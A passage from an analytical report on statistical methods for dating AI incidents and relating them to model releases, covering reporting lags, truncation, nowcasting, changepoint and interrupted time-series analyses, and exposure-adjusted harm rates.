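The median incident date is 10 January 2026, three weeks before the period began, but the dates vary widely. Incident 1470, in which an AI agent completed a task reserved for a new volunteer on a software project, is dated 27 April and was in the database by the end of that month. Incident 1428, about a British betting company's profiling of a recovering gambler, is dated July 2017, at least eight and a half years before it was added.

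These intervals run from the incident to its entry, so they include the reporting lag. The title of the betting case, for example, refers to a finding by the UK High Court, and much of the eight and a half years may have passed before the public could learn of the case. To isolate the lag between report and entry, a researcher would also need the date of each incident's earliest report.

The Balkan cases are a better indication of editorial delay, since Atherton found them in existing local reports. One of the fake advertisements, imitating the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, has an incident date in December 2023 but was entered more than two years later. That delay probably reflects when the editors of an English-language database turned to Croatian sources, and has little to do with how quickly anyone spotted the fake.

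The number of new records per quarter also depends on this work. Atherton reports that the AIID added 108 records from November 2025 to January 2026 and 109 in the following three months. In the next roundup, Atherton reports 148 from May to July. Without the incident dates, this 36% rise could reflect more failures, more coverage or more searching through old newspapers.

### Why a release cannot stand in for the start of harm

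Articles that give no date for a harm often give the product's launch date, but Allmendinger and colleagues told their coders not to use it as the date of the harm. They also ruled out the dates of tests, demonstrations, patents, lawsuits, first reports and flaws that nobody exploited. For a harm that built up gradually, coders looked for the first dated harmful exchange or output. For a wrongful arrest after a false face-recognition match, they used the day of the arrest.

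The rule keeps the time from release to harm separate from the time from harm to public report. If nobody knew when the pharmacy's customer took the wrong dose, and a coder entered the model's release date, 3 March 2025, instead, the recorded time from release to harm would fall from 348 days to zero. The recorded time from harm to the newspaper story would rise from 95 days to 443.

The coders could use the release date as the date of harm only if a system had no use except harm, such as a "nudify" app, which turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. For these apps, the time from release to harm is zero by definition, so anyone measuring that interval should leave them out.

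Under another instruction, if an article places a harm somewhere between a launch and a later report, coders record only the parts of the date that the launch and report share, often just the year. Converting that year to 1 January can then date the harm before the launch. This matters little in a study of company filings, but a study of release dates would have to keep the original range.

A long delay between a harm and its record date can also lead analysts to attribute the harm to the wrong version of a model. If GPT-5 had harmed someone on 20 August 2025, shortly after its release, a record date 117 days later would fall on 15 December. OpenAI updated the model in October, so an analyst who matched the record date with the most recent version would attribute the harm to the update. The analyst would also put the time from release to harm at about two months, when it was a couple of weeks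 at most.

Nor can a researcher take a median reporting lag from these studies and add it to a median release-to-harm time from somewhere else. Medians do not add up in this way, as three invented incidents show:

| Incident | Release to harm | Harm to first report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 days | 300 days | 302 days |
| B | 60 days | 2 days | 62 days |
| C | 300 days | 60 days | 360 days |
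| Median | 60 days | 60 days | 302 days |

The two medians add up to 120 days, but the median total is 302 days. Means add up to the mean total if they come from the same incidents, but a few extreme delays can dominate them, as in the vehicle curve. A reliable figure for the time from release to first report therefore requires all three dates for each incident.

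## Why recent releases can seem to fail sooner

Researchers can use an incident database to measure lags only for harms that someone has already reported. Reported harms from five years ago include some that came out at once and many that took years, while those from last month include only harms that were reported quickly. Statisticians call this right truncation, which means that events are missing from the data because they had not yet been reported when researchers collected it.

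*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives an example from the first weeks of COVID-19, based on records of people who had died by 5 April 2020. A patient whose symptoms began on 20 March would be in those records only if they had died within 16 days. For a patient whose symptoms began on 31 March, the limit was five days. The recorded patients who fell ill later would therefore show a shorter average time from symptoms to death, even if the disease took the same course in both groups.

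The same thing happens with AI models. Suppose two models each cause 100 harms on the day of their release, and the reports arrive at the same pace for both:

| Time since release | New reports | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Months 2 to 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Months 4 to 12 | 20 | 80 |
| Months 13 to 24 | 20 | 100 |

One of two identical models came out 24 months ago and the other 3 months ago. A researcher who downloads the database today finds 100 reports about the older model, 40% of them from month 1, and 60 about the newer model, 67% of them from month 1. If the reports are spread evenly within each period, the mean lag is 5.7 months for the older model and 1 month for the newer one. The newer model seems safer and quicker to fail because 40 of its reports are still to come. A developer who trusted these figures might stop watching it closely after three months.

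Recent releases can seem to fail sooner even if their harms don't all occur on release day. A failure appears in the data only if the release-to-harm time, the reporting lag and the entry lag add up to less than the time between the release and the download. In a copy of a database downloaded on 1 December 2026, any failure of GPT-5, released in August 2025, must have appeared within about 16 months of release. Failures of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, could have taken up to about 30 months. GPT-5 would therefore tend to show shorter delays even if the two models failed in the same way. A similar problem arises in drug safety. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* deals with the time from the start of a treatment to a side effect, which researchers can observe only if it is shorter than the time since the treatment began.

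The simplest remedy is to compare the models at the same age. Three months after its release, the older model also had 60 reports, 67% of them from month 1. This comparison is fair if reporting habits have not changed. However, it requires knowing what the database contained at the time, and it ignores everything learned about the older model since then.

### Dividing by the share already reported

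A researcher who wants the full number of harms can estimate how many reports are still missing. Let F(t) be the share of reports expected within time t of the harm, estimated from older cases. Then:

**estimated number of harms = reports so far ÷ F(t)**

In the example, F(3 months) is 0.6, so the newer model's 60 reports give 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 harms. After one month, the calculation would have been 40 ÷ 0.4, which is also 100. Insurers similarly have to estimate how many accidents customers have yet to report. *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) weights each reported claim by one divided by the probability that its report would have arrived by now. In the example, this weighting counts each of the 60 reports as about 1.67 harms.

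The time t runs from the harm, which matters once harms are spread over several months. Suppose another model causes 100 harms on the first day of each of its first three months, with the same reporting pattern. At the end of the third month, the researcher would find:

| Harms from | Time for reports to arrive | Reports so far | F(t) | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 3 months | 60 | 0.6 | 100 |
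| Month 2 | 2 months | 50 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Month 3 | 1 month | 40 | 0.4 | 100 |

The raw counts fall by a third, from 60 to 40, though the model is as harmful as ever. Dividing the total of 150 reports by F(3 months) would also be wrong, giving 250 harms instead of 300, because each month's count needs its own divisor.

Nowcasting means estimating how many events have already happened, including those nobody has reported yet. Health agencies need these estimates to tell whether an outbreak is ending or recent cases just haven't been reported yet. *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak* addresses this problem for an outbreak of dangerous *E. coli* bacteria.

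Published counts of AI incidents often come without any such correction. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts AIID incidents by year and warns that the figures for past years keep changing. The chart, dated April 2025, ended with 2024, so an incident from December 2024 had at most about four months to enter the count, while one from 2019 had more than five years.

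### Estimating delays from incomplete data

All of this depends on knowing F. If a researcher pooled the reports on the two identical models, 80 of the 160 would come from month 1, giving an estimate of 50% for F(1 month) when the true value is 40%. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that ignoring truncation can make the estimated mean delay too short. The published version of the guide explains that the error is largest while an epidemic is growing, because a large share of the cases are then recent. Rising numbers of AI incidents would have the same effect.

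One solution is to take account of how long each case was under observation. A researcher asks how probable a lag was, given that only lags up to a certain length could have appeared in the data:

**probability of an observed lag = f(lag) ÷ F(length of observation)**

Here f(lag) is the probability of that lag among all cases. For the newer model, the probability of a report in month 1 is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%, which matches the data. The same delay pattern explains both models, so the researcher has no reason to think one fails faster. In practice, the researcher tries many delay patterns and keeps the one that makes all the observed lags most probable.

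Another solution is to work backwards from the longest delays. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola developed this method in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (1988) to study people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions. Nobody knew how many people had been infected, only who had developed AIDS by a certain date. *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (2023) traces the idea of reversing time to a 1976 paper by Ware and DeMets.

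An ordinary hazard rate is the share of still-unreported cases whose reports arrive in a given period. With truncated data there is no way to calculate it, because the number of unreported cases is unknown. The reverse-time hazard is the share of the cases reported by the end of a period whose reports arrived during that period. It requires only reports that exist, taken from models observed for long enough. For the two identical models:

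| Period | Models observed long enough | Reports by the end of the period | Reports during the period | Reverse-time hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 13 to 24 | Older | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Months 4 to 12 | Older | 80 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Months 2 to 3 | Both | 120 | 40 | 0.33 |

If 20% of all reports arrived in months 13 to 24, then 80% arrived earlier. Of those, 75% arrived before month 4, and two thirds of the remainder arrived in month 1:

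- F(12 months) = 1 − 0.20 = 0.80
- F(3 months) = 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60
- F(1 month) = 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40

The calculation uses the reports on both models and still recovers the right shares. *The analysis of delays in disease reporting* (Brookmeyer and Liao, 1990) and *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) turned the approach into regression methods that let the delay depend on the kind of case. A researcher could use these methods to estimate separate delay patterns for AI incidents such as deepfakes and wrongful arrests.

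None of these methods shows what happens beyond the longest observation period. The calculation above assumes that no reports arrive after 24 months, which two years of data cannot confirm. If another 25 reports per model arrived later, F(24 months) would be 0.8 instead of 1, and the newer model's true total would be 125.

A fitted curve can be extended to the later period, but the resulting estimate may be badly wrong. Seaman and colleagues had the dates of symptoms for 304 people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. The average time from symptoms to death in this sample was 7.1 days. This is far below the true average, but the data aren't enough to determine how far. After correction for truncation, the estimated average was between 19 and 36 days for one type of curve, depending on the method. Estimates of the share of eventual deaths that would take more than 30 days ranged from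 21% to 88%, compared with 2% in the sample.

This problem is worst for new kinds of AI harm, because no case is old enough to reveal the long delays. *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays* (2025) uses information from other data when the observation period is too short. A researcher could similarly use the delay pattern of an older kind of harm, but only if there is reason to think that both kinds come to light in the same way.

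### Models that have had no incident yet

A model with no recorded incident raises a different problem, called right censoring. The researcher knows when the model came out, and therefore that its time to a first reported incident is longer than its current age. With right truncation, the researcher doesn't know that the missing case exists.

Suppose ten companies each released a model six months ago. Four of the models had their first reported incident after 1, 2, 3 and 5 months, and six have had none. A researcher with only an incident database would see just those four models and calculate an average of 2.75 months. With a list of all ten releases, the researcher could tell that fewer than half had a reported incident within six months, so the median time to a first report is longer than six months.

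Censoring does less damage than truncation. A researcher with the full list of models knows that 10% had an incident in the first month and 40% within six months, and later events will not change these figures. With truncation, the researcher doesn't know the total number of models, so even the share for the first month is wrong. Studies of how soon models fail should therefore start from a list of releases, search for incidents involving each model, and include the models for which they find none.

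The two problems can still occur together. One of the six models may have harmed someone in its second month without the press hearing of it, so "no incident yet" can only mean that none has been reported. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) describes the general case, in which late reports leave the count of events right-censored and the observed delays right-truncated.

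### What a conflict database shows about late reports

The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED) records political violence and protests around the world and, like the AI databases, relies heavily on news reports. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), Razakason, Racek and colleagues downloaded the latest weekly version every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each African event first appeared. They needed these copies because ACLED's own timestamp changes whenever someone edits a record.

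The 30 June copy of the database had 445 events for the week beginning 17 June, 51% of the 870 it had for that week by December. Dividing 445 by 0.51 gives roughly the later figure. An analyst with only the June copy could have mistaken the shortfall for a lull in the fighting.

Over the whole period, more than half of the events appeared in ACLED within two weeks, about 84% within 20 weeks and about 90% within 100 weeks. The rise from 84% to 90% is so slow largely because ACLED sometimes adds old events in bulk. On 28 January 2025 alone, it added 3,901 events from South Sudan that were more than 40 weeks old, all from one source. Razakason and colleagues removed the largest such batches because they reflect when an archive arrived rather than how quickly events are usually reported. The AIID has the same problem on a smaller scale when an editor searches back through a country's local press.

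The delays also varied by event and country. Deadlier events tended to appear sooner, and protests appeared faster than battles or violence against civilians, after adjusting for differences between countries. Reporting was fastest in democracies, slower in closed autocracies, and slowest in electoral autocracies, which hold elections but aren't democratic. In Sudan, many events appeared within the first five weeks, while in Cameroon the chance that a still-missing event would appear peaked around week 13. Using one F for all of Africa would therefore overestimate recent violence in Sudan and underestimate it in Cameroon.

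Even this sample is incomplete, because it could include an event from May 2025 only if the event appeared by 1 June. But Razakason and colleagues also included older events that first appeared during the year, and these had long delays. If the number of events is steady, the two effects roughly balance. They describe the delays without correcting the counts for them, and regard the description as a first step towards nowcasting.

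The study is a useful model for research on AI incidents because it measures the delay before an event enters the database, and a correction has to be based on that delay. Its 52,793 events were enough to compare countries and types of violence, whereas the AIID adds only 100 to 150 records a quarter.

### Corrections used for AI incidents

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies nowcasting to the AIID. The researchers raised the counts only for recent months, based on the share of reports they expected to be missing. They corrected as many months as the 95th percentile of the observed lags, which was six months for autonomous vehicles and four for deepfakes. For deepfakes, they multiplied the latest month's count by up to five, which is the correction when only 20% of a month's reports have arrived.

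This is better than treating the latest months as complete, but the correction is probably still too small. The observed lags are truncated, so their 95th percentile is likely to be too short. If the study's own log-normal curve for vehicles is measured in days, it implies that only about 82% of reports arrive within six months. A count at the end of the corrected period should then still be divided by 0.82, which would raise it by more than a fifth.

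Each lag also ends when a report is published, not when it enters the database. If a newspaper exposes a deepfake the next day and an AIID editor adds it five months later, the lag counts as one day, but the incident is missing from every copy of the database made in between. When the researchers divided the deepfake series into five periods, they found a decline from February to September 2025. Late entries could account for part of that decline, because a four-month correction would not reach back to February.

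A separate project to forecast how many incidents the AIID will record used a simpler year-to-date adjustment. It divided the number of incidents so far this year by the share of the annual total that earlier years had reached by the same month. If the AIID has 150 incidents from January to September, and those months usually account for 75% of a year's incidents, the estimate for the full year is 200.

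This adjustment accounts for the months still to come but not for late reports from the months already past. Suppose 150 incidents had happened by the end of September, but only 120 were in the database. The adjustment would give 120 ÷ 0.75 = 160 incidents for the year instead of the correct 200. The gap doesn't appear in earlier years, because most of their late reports have arrived. The project acknowledged that reporting lags would make its total too low. It also switched the adjustment off when testing its forecasts on past years, so those tests don't measure how well the adjustment works.

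The project proposed using weekly copies of the AI Incident Database (AIID), which go back to March 2021, to measure the lag. This would apply the ACLED method to AI incidents and include the entry lag, which the AIID's own "Reporting Lag" chart leaves out.

### Where correction fails

Dividing by F assumes that reports on new harms arrive as quickly as reports on old ones did. Suppose journalists have become faster, so that 80 of the newer model's 100 harms are public within three months instead of 60. The old F would give 80 ÷ 0.6 = 133 harms, a third too many. If 60 of the 80 reports came in month 1, the share would be 75% instead of the expected 67%, a hint that reporting has sped up. But with only 80 reports, a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

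Truncation also affects comparisons of lags over time, which makes it hard to tell whether reporting has become faster. For example, recorded lags for deepfake incidents were shorter after 2021 than before 2019. In a database copy from October 2025, an incident from March 2024 could have a lag of at most 19 months, while one from March 2017 could have a lag of up to five years, the maximum the researchers allowed. Reporting may well have become much faster, but truncation exaggerates the change. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* leaves delays that change over time to future work.

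Small counts are another problem. The AIID has between zero and four vehicle incidents a month, and none in 57% of months. When F is 0.2, one report becomes an estimate of five harms and two become an estimate of ten, but zero stays zero. A month without reports can still have had harms. If four happened and each had a 40% chance of being public by now, there is a 13% chance that none would be.

A single corrected count can hide a lot of uncertainty, especially when it is based on few reports. If harms occur independently, the 60 reports on the newer model give an estimate of 100 harms, with a 95% interval of about 76 to 129. Two reports with an F of 0.4 give an estimate of five, with an interval from less than one to 18. These intervals treat F as known, so the real uncertainty is greater. For most individual models, a corrected monthly count would be very uncertain, and pooling several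 months or similar models would be safer.

A delay model cannot correct for harms that nobody ever reports, because F describes only the timing of reports that eventually arrive. If each of the two identical models had caused 200 harms and half of them never became public, the tables of reports would stay the same and the corrected total would still be 100. Mengesha and colleagues think AI harms are so widely underreported that even a database that counts some incidents more than once probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

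Comparisons between models are also skewed if one model's harms are more likely to become public than another's. Suppose a consumer chatbot and an internal company tool each cause 200 harms, and the public eventually hears of half of the chatbot's harms but only a tenth of the tool's. Even a perfect correction for late reports would give 100 harms for the chatbot and 20 for the tool.

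## Incident counts set against release dates

Few incident records name a model version, so researchers who want to relate failures to releases mostly count incidents by week, month or year and look for a change near a release. Studies have done this for deepfakes, faults in cloud services and reports of malicious internet addresses. In the deepfake study, the tools named as the likely cause came out more than a year after the incident count changed.

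### A changepoint before its supposed cause

A changepoint is a date at which a statistical method finds a lasting shift in a time series. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* places one in March 2022 for the AIID's deepfake incidents. The paper's monthly averages imply about 14 incidents in the five years to February 2022 and about 280 in the next 43 months. However, the raw counts stayed low throughout 2022 and surged in 2023.

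The dates differ because the researchers did not search the raw counts. They first built a model that predicted each month's incidents from three things: the trend over time, the number of Google searches for "deepfake", and the availability of deepfake software. To measure availability, they added up the stars (a kind of bookmark) that users had given eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. They then compared the actual and predicted counts:

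**excess = log(actual incidents ÷ predicted incidents)**

An excess of zero means there were as many incidents as expected from the trend, public attention and available software. An algorithm called PELT divided this series into periods with different averages. It applies a penalty for each extra break so it doesn't split the series at every random fluctuation. The last period ran from March 2022 to the end of the data in September 2025, and its average excess was 0.43 standard deviations above the mean.

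The paper links the changepoint to the "mainstream release" of Roop and FaceFusion, two programs that replace one person's face with another's. But Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's GitHub repository to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023, which are 14 and 17 months after the changepoint. Someone could have shared an early version elsewhere before then, but that would hardly count as a mainstream release.

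The two programs therefore can't explain the break, though they may have contributed to incidents from mid-2023 onwards. Older face-swapping software such as DeepFaceLab could have played a part in 2022, as could growing interest among journalists and editors. The break could also come from the statistical model itself, because its date changes with the settings:

| Setting | Start of the high-risk period |
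|---|---|
| Main analysis | March 2022 |
| Lower penalty for extra breaks | January 2023 |
| Stars lose half their weight every 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight every 24 months, in the same check | September 2021 |

The last row is puzzling because the main analysis also uses 24 months and the same penalty. The researchers emphasise that all versions show the same pattern, with low risk early on and high risk later. This is good evidence that recorded deepfake incidents rose relative to the model's predictions. But to compare the rise with release dates, we need to know the month it happened, and the candidate dates are up to 16 months apart. Even the latest, January 2023, is before Roop's release.

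The early data are also very sparse. There were about 14 incidents in 60 months, so at least 46 months had none, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The excess for most of the early period therefore depends on how the researchers filled in those months. They also chose a model setting that fitted the counts less well than an alternative, because the better fit left too little variation for PELT to analyze. However, they found the same low-to-high pattern with the other settings they tried.

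The paper's tests of individual policies show how misleading such sparse data can be. For each of 22 events, the researchers compared the average excess in the three months before with that in the three months after. TikTok's policy update of August 2020 registered as a large, statistically significant improvement. But at the average rates for that time, the whole six months would contain only one or two deepfake incidents, too few to show a visible drop in harm.

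### Before and after GPT-4 and ChatGPT

Microsoft's internal records avoid some of the problems of press-based data. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the volume of incidents rose to nearly ten times its level in the GPT-3.5 era, with increases at every level of severity.

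The incidents were service faults, not harms to the public. Of the severe cases the researchers studied in depth, about half involved poor performance, over a third were failed deployments, and only 14.5% were "invalid inference", the category for problems with the model's output. A count made up mostly of slow responses and failed deployments is little help in estimating how soon a model gives dangerous advice.

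Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the millions of users drawn by the popularity of GPT models, not to any defect in GPT-4. This explanation is plausible, but the study has no usage figures to test it. A tenfold rise in faults would mean half as many faults per request if requests grew twentyfold, but five times as many if requests only doubled. Microsoft's policy is to publish normalised numbers, so outsiders cannot combine its fault counts with usage data from elsewhere.

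Part of the increase could come from how the researchers found incidents. They included incidents filed under a generative AI service, as well as others with words such as "GPT", "OpenAI" or "LLM" in the title. Engineers probably used these words more often as the products spread through the company. The data also come from a single company, and almost half of the services were still in development or preview.

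Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used a more formal design called an interrupted time series. It fits one trend before an event and another after it, and estimates the jump between them:

**weekly reports = β₀ + β₁ × weeks since the start + β₂ × (0 before the release, 1 after) + β₃ × weeks since the release**

β₁ is the weekly trend before the release, β₂ is the immediate jump and β₃ is the change in the trend. The release date was 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Luu and Samuel applied the model to two public collections of reports. AbuseIPDB collects reports of IP addresses (numerical labels for devices on the internet) involved in spam, hacking and other abuse. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

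| | Malicious IP addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Total reports | 464,190,074 | 281,115 |
| Earlier trend, per week | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at ChatGPT's release | +1,120,000 a week | +722 a week |
| Change in trend, per week | −16,670 | +10.2 |

Both jumps were statistically significant. IP addresses rose about 24%, and scams about 76%, above where the earlier trend would have put them at the end of November 2022. Scam reports then grew faster than before. The decline in the IP-address trend was not significant (p = 0.079). If the true trend had stayed the same, a change at least this large would occur about 8% of the time.

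Luu and Samuel call this decline trivial beside the jump of 1.12 million, but it accumulates every week. After 48 weeks, roughly the period they observed, it would have removed about 800,000 of the extra weekly reports, or 70% of the jump. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true change in trend could have erased the jump entirely or left it slightly larger. The data are therefore stronger evidence that reports rose suddenly around the end of 2022 than that the rise lasted.

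It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused the rise, because the reports list IP addresses or scams, with no evidence that anyone used AI. For ChatGPT to have caused an immediate jump, criminals would have had to start using it within days of its release. Changes in reporting could also have caused the rise, for example if more companies connected their security systems to AbuseIPDB. AbuseIPDB publishes only the latest 30 days of data, so Luu and Samuel had to collect older lists from a web archive, and gaps in the archive could also affect the weekly totals.

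The jumps remained significant in checks that used a different kind of time-series model and, for the scams, allowed for the price of Bitcoin. But these checks used the same cut-off date, so they can't show that anything special happened in that week. A simple test would repeat the analysis with each of the other weeks as the supposed release date. If many of those weeks also produced large, significant jumps, the jumps at ChatGPT's launch would mean much less.

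Luu and Samuel note that a control series would also help. It could count reports of a type of abuse that chatbots do little to assist but that the same people report through the same website. A jump in both series would suggest a change in reporting, whereas a jump only in the offences that AI makes easier would be more persuasive evidence that AI had contributed.

### More use means more incidents

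The annual number of AIID incidents was 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index as cited by Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*. That is an increase of about 56% in the first year and 55% in the second. These totals are often taken as a sign that AI is getting more dangerous, but they also depend on how much people use it:

**expected incidents = risk per use × exposure**

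Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur. An invented chatbot with a constant risk of one reported harm per million conversations shows how it affects timing:

| Month after release | Conversations | Expected incidents | Incidents per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 million | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 million | 40 | 1 |

More than half of the incidents occur in the third month. An analyst who has only the dates might conclude that the chatbot's faults take time to emerge, or that the chatbot is getting worse, even though its risk has not changed.

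The opposite can happen when a company replaces the model behind a popular chatbot. If the chatbot already had 40 million conversations a month, an equally safe new version would produce 40 incidents in its first month, four times as many as the original did. The new version would seem to fail sooner only because it started with more users. Meanwhile, the old version's incidents would drop even if nobody had fixed anything.

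In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the growth of incidents with the growth of use across the industry. Their incident index combines AIID records about generative AI, disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawsuits. Their usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on model access. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose about 3.8-fold and the usage index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

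The direction of this result is fairly robust to the choice of data. With any single source left out, the 2025 ratio was still only 11% to 31% of its 2023 level. But many of the "incidents" are not harms. A banned account, for example, may mean Anthropic prevented a harm, and more bans may mean better detection. The usage index is also inflated by models that reason at length, because they process far more text for each answer.

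AIID records alone roughly doubled while spending on access grew 25-fold. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown as AI failures have become routine and less newsworthy. If so, part of the apparent drop in incidents relative to spending is due to reduced coverage.

Their only comparison within one company shows a much smaller decline. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold. The ratio of actions and reports to messages therefore fell by about 12%, compared with an average of 56% a year for the industry-wide indexes. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's investment in detection uncovered more violations. That may be right, but the difference also shows how much the result depends on what counts as an incident.

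The deepfake study has a similar problem. From February to September 2025, the AIID had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. But in the version of the analysis with more breaks, the adjusted risk for those months was close to average because the number of GitHub stars had grown so much. Stars are a poor measure of exposure because many people who star a program never run it, and one user can make thousands of fakes without starring anything.

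Adjusting for use doesn't remove the effect of publicity either. Jiao and colleagues describe the rise in malicious-use incidents involving children in 2023–2025 as consistent with the growing visibility of such cases. In the deepfake model, a month with Google searches one standard deviation above average had an estimated 88% more incidents, but this effect was not statistically significant. A release that makes news can therefore raise both the use of a model and the chance that a journalist reports its failures.

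### Chatbots and self-harm

The most detailed attempt to separate harm from exposure is a case study by Mengesha and colleagues. They asked how many conversations about suicide or self-harm between US users and chatbots included a response that encouraged the user or failed to discourage them, and compared 2024 with 2025.

The AIID had two matching records for 2024, both describing individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 records included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite narratives. Individual cases had therefore tripled, while total matches had risen sixfold.

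The researchers also had a language model estimate how many harmful conversations each record represented. The estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two of the composite records, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. Some of OpenAI's users had presumably shown such signs in 2024 as well, but the company had not yet published a figure.

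Because the records were such a poor guide, Mengesha and colleagues made separate estimates in three steps:

1. They combined figures on ChatGPT's users, web traffic and the share of users in the US. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, the share OpenAI had reported for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
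3. They multiplied the number of conversations by the estimated share of undesired responses: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Undesired responses (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
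| Undesired responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | Down 44% |

Total harm grew, but use grew faster, so the average conversation became safer. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "mitigating". When they allowed for errors of up to about a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating", in which both use and harm per use increase.

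The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the rate of undesired responses, so the two measures are not independent. Once that rate fell, harm was bound to grow more slowly than use. The rate comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models on "challenging" conversations, which may be harder than typical ones. Applying it to the whole industry also became less reliable as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%.

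The estimates also cannot measure the effect of GPT-5's release, because the calculation assumes that undesired responses fell from 60% to 20% when the model was released. A matching improvement in the results would only reflect that assumption.

The yearly totals also hide this assumed improvement after a release. If the shares are right, the monthly number of undesired responses fell by more than half between July and August 2025, even though more people were using chatbots. The total for 2025 was still higher than for 2024 because of the months before August.

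Taken at face value, the estimates also imply that reporting changed. The AIID had about 0.8 matching records per million undesired responses in 2024 and 3 per million in 2025. The rate nearly doubled even when only individual cases are counted. Wider press interest after the first lawsuits could explain this, but so could an increase in severe cases that an average over all conversations doesn't reveal.

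This approach works only where some measure of use exists. Mengesha and colleagues judged cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable because attackers don't disclose how often they use AI, and many failed attempts go unreported. Robotaxis are easier to study, since California collects data on their mileage.

### The lag that chance alone produces

One way to study timing is to count the days between each incident and the latest release before it. Researchers then need to compare the average with the one that chance would produce, because every incident happens some number of days after the latest release, even if the release had nothing to do with it. An average of ten days, for example, would not by itself show that new models fail quickly.

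This benchmark is easy to calculate if incidents are spread evenly over time. Let X be the gap between one release and the next. A long gap takes up more of the calendar, so the probability that an incident falls in a particular gap is proportional to the gap's length, x. Within that gap, the incident comes on average x/2 days after the release. Averaging over all the gaps gives:

**mean days since the latest release = Σ (x ÷ Σx) × (x ÷ 2) = E[X²] ÷ (2E[X])**

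E[X] is the average gap and E[X²] is the average of the squared gaps. If the gaps alternate between 30 and 90 days, a quarter of the incidents fall in the short gaps, on average 15 days after a release. The other three quarters fall in the long gaps, on average 45 days after a release. The overall mean is 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 45 = 37.5 days. Halving the average gap would give 30 days, which is too short because an incident is more likely to fall in a long gap.

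| Releases | Mean days since the latest release | Incidents within 7 days of a release |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps alternating between 30 and 90 days | 37.5 | 12% |
| Every 60 days | 30 | 12% |
| Every 20 days | 10 | 35% |

If a company moved from the first pattern to the last, its apparent lag would fall by almost three quarters, and about a third of all incidents would come within a week of a release. Faster releases alone would cause both changes, even if the company's models were no worse and nobody was finding faults sooner.

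The lag also depends on which releases are counted. Including minor updates as well as major models, or pooling releases from several companies, shortens the gaps. An analyst could reduce a lag from 37.5 days to ten this way with the same incident dates.

Frequent releases also limit how long the lag can be. If a company releases a new version every 20 days, no incident can come more than 20 days after the latest release. Suppose a model harms someone two days after its release, and the database lists the case under a date 117 days later, the median delay that Allmendinger and colleagues found. The company would have released five more versions by then, and the incident would appear to have happened 19 days after the fifth.

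The formula needs adjusting when the number of incidents is growing. Take two periods of equal length, with 100 incidents in the first and 300 in the second. If the company released a model every 60 days in the first period and every 20 days in the second, the average lags expected by chance are 30 and 10 days. The average for all 400 incidents is then 15 days, while the formula gives 20 for the whole calendar. With real data, an analyst can shuffle the incident dates many times within each month, which preserves the growth, and recalculate the average each time.

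The same reasoning applies to changepoints. If releases are 30 and 90 days apart, every date is within 45 days of one, so any changepoint will have a release nearby. Chen and colleagues date the GPT-3.5 model to March 2022, the same month as the deepfake changepoint. GPT-3.5 generates text and can't swap faces, but someone with only a list of major AI releases might well have mistaken it for the cause.

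### What a sound study would need

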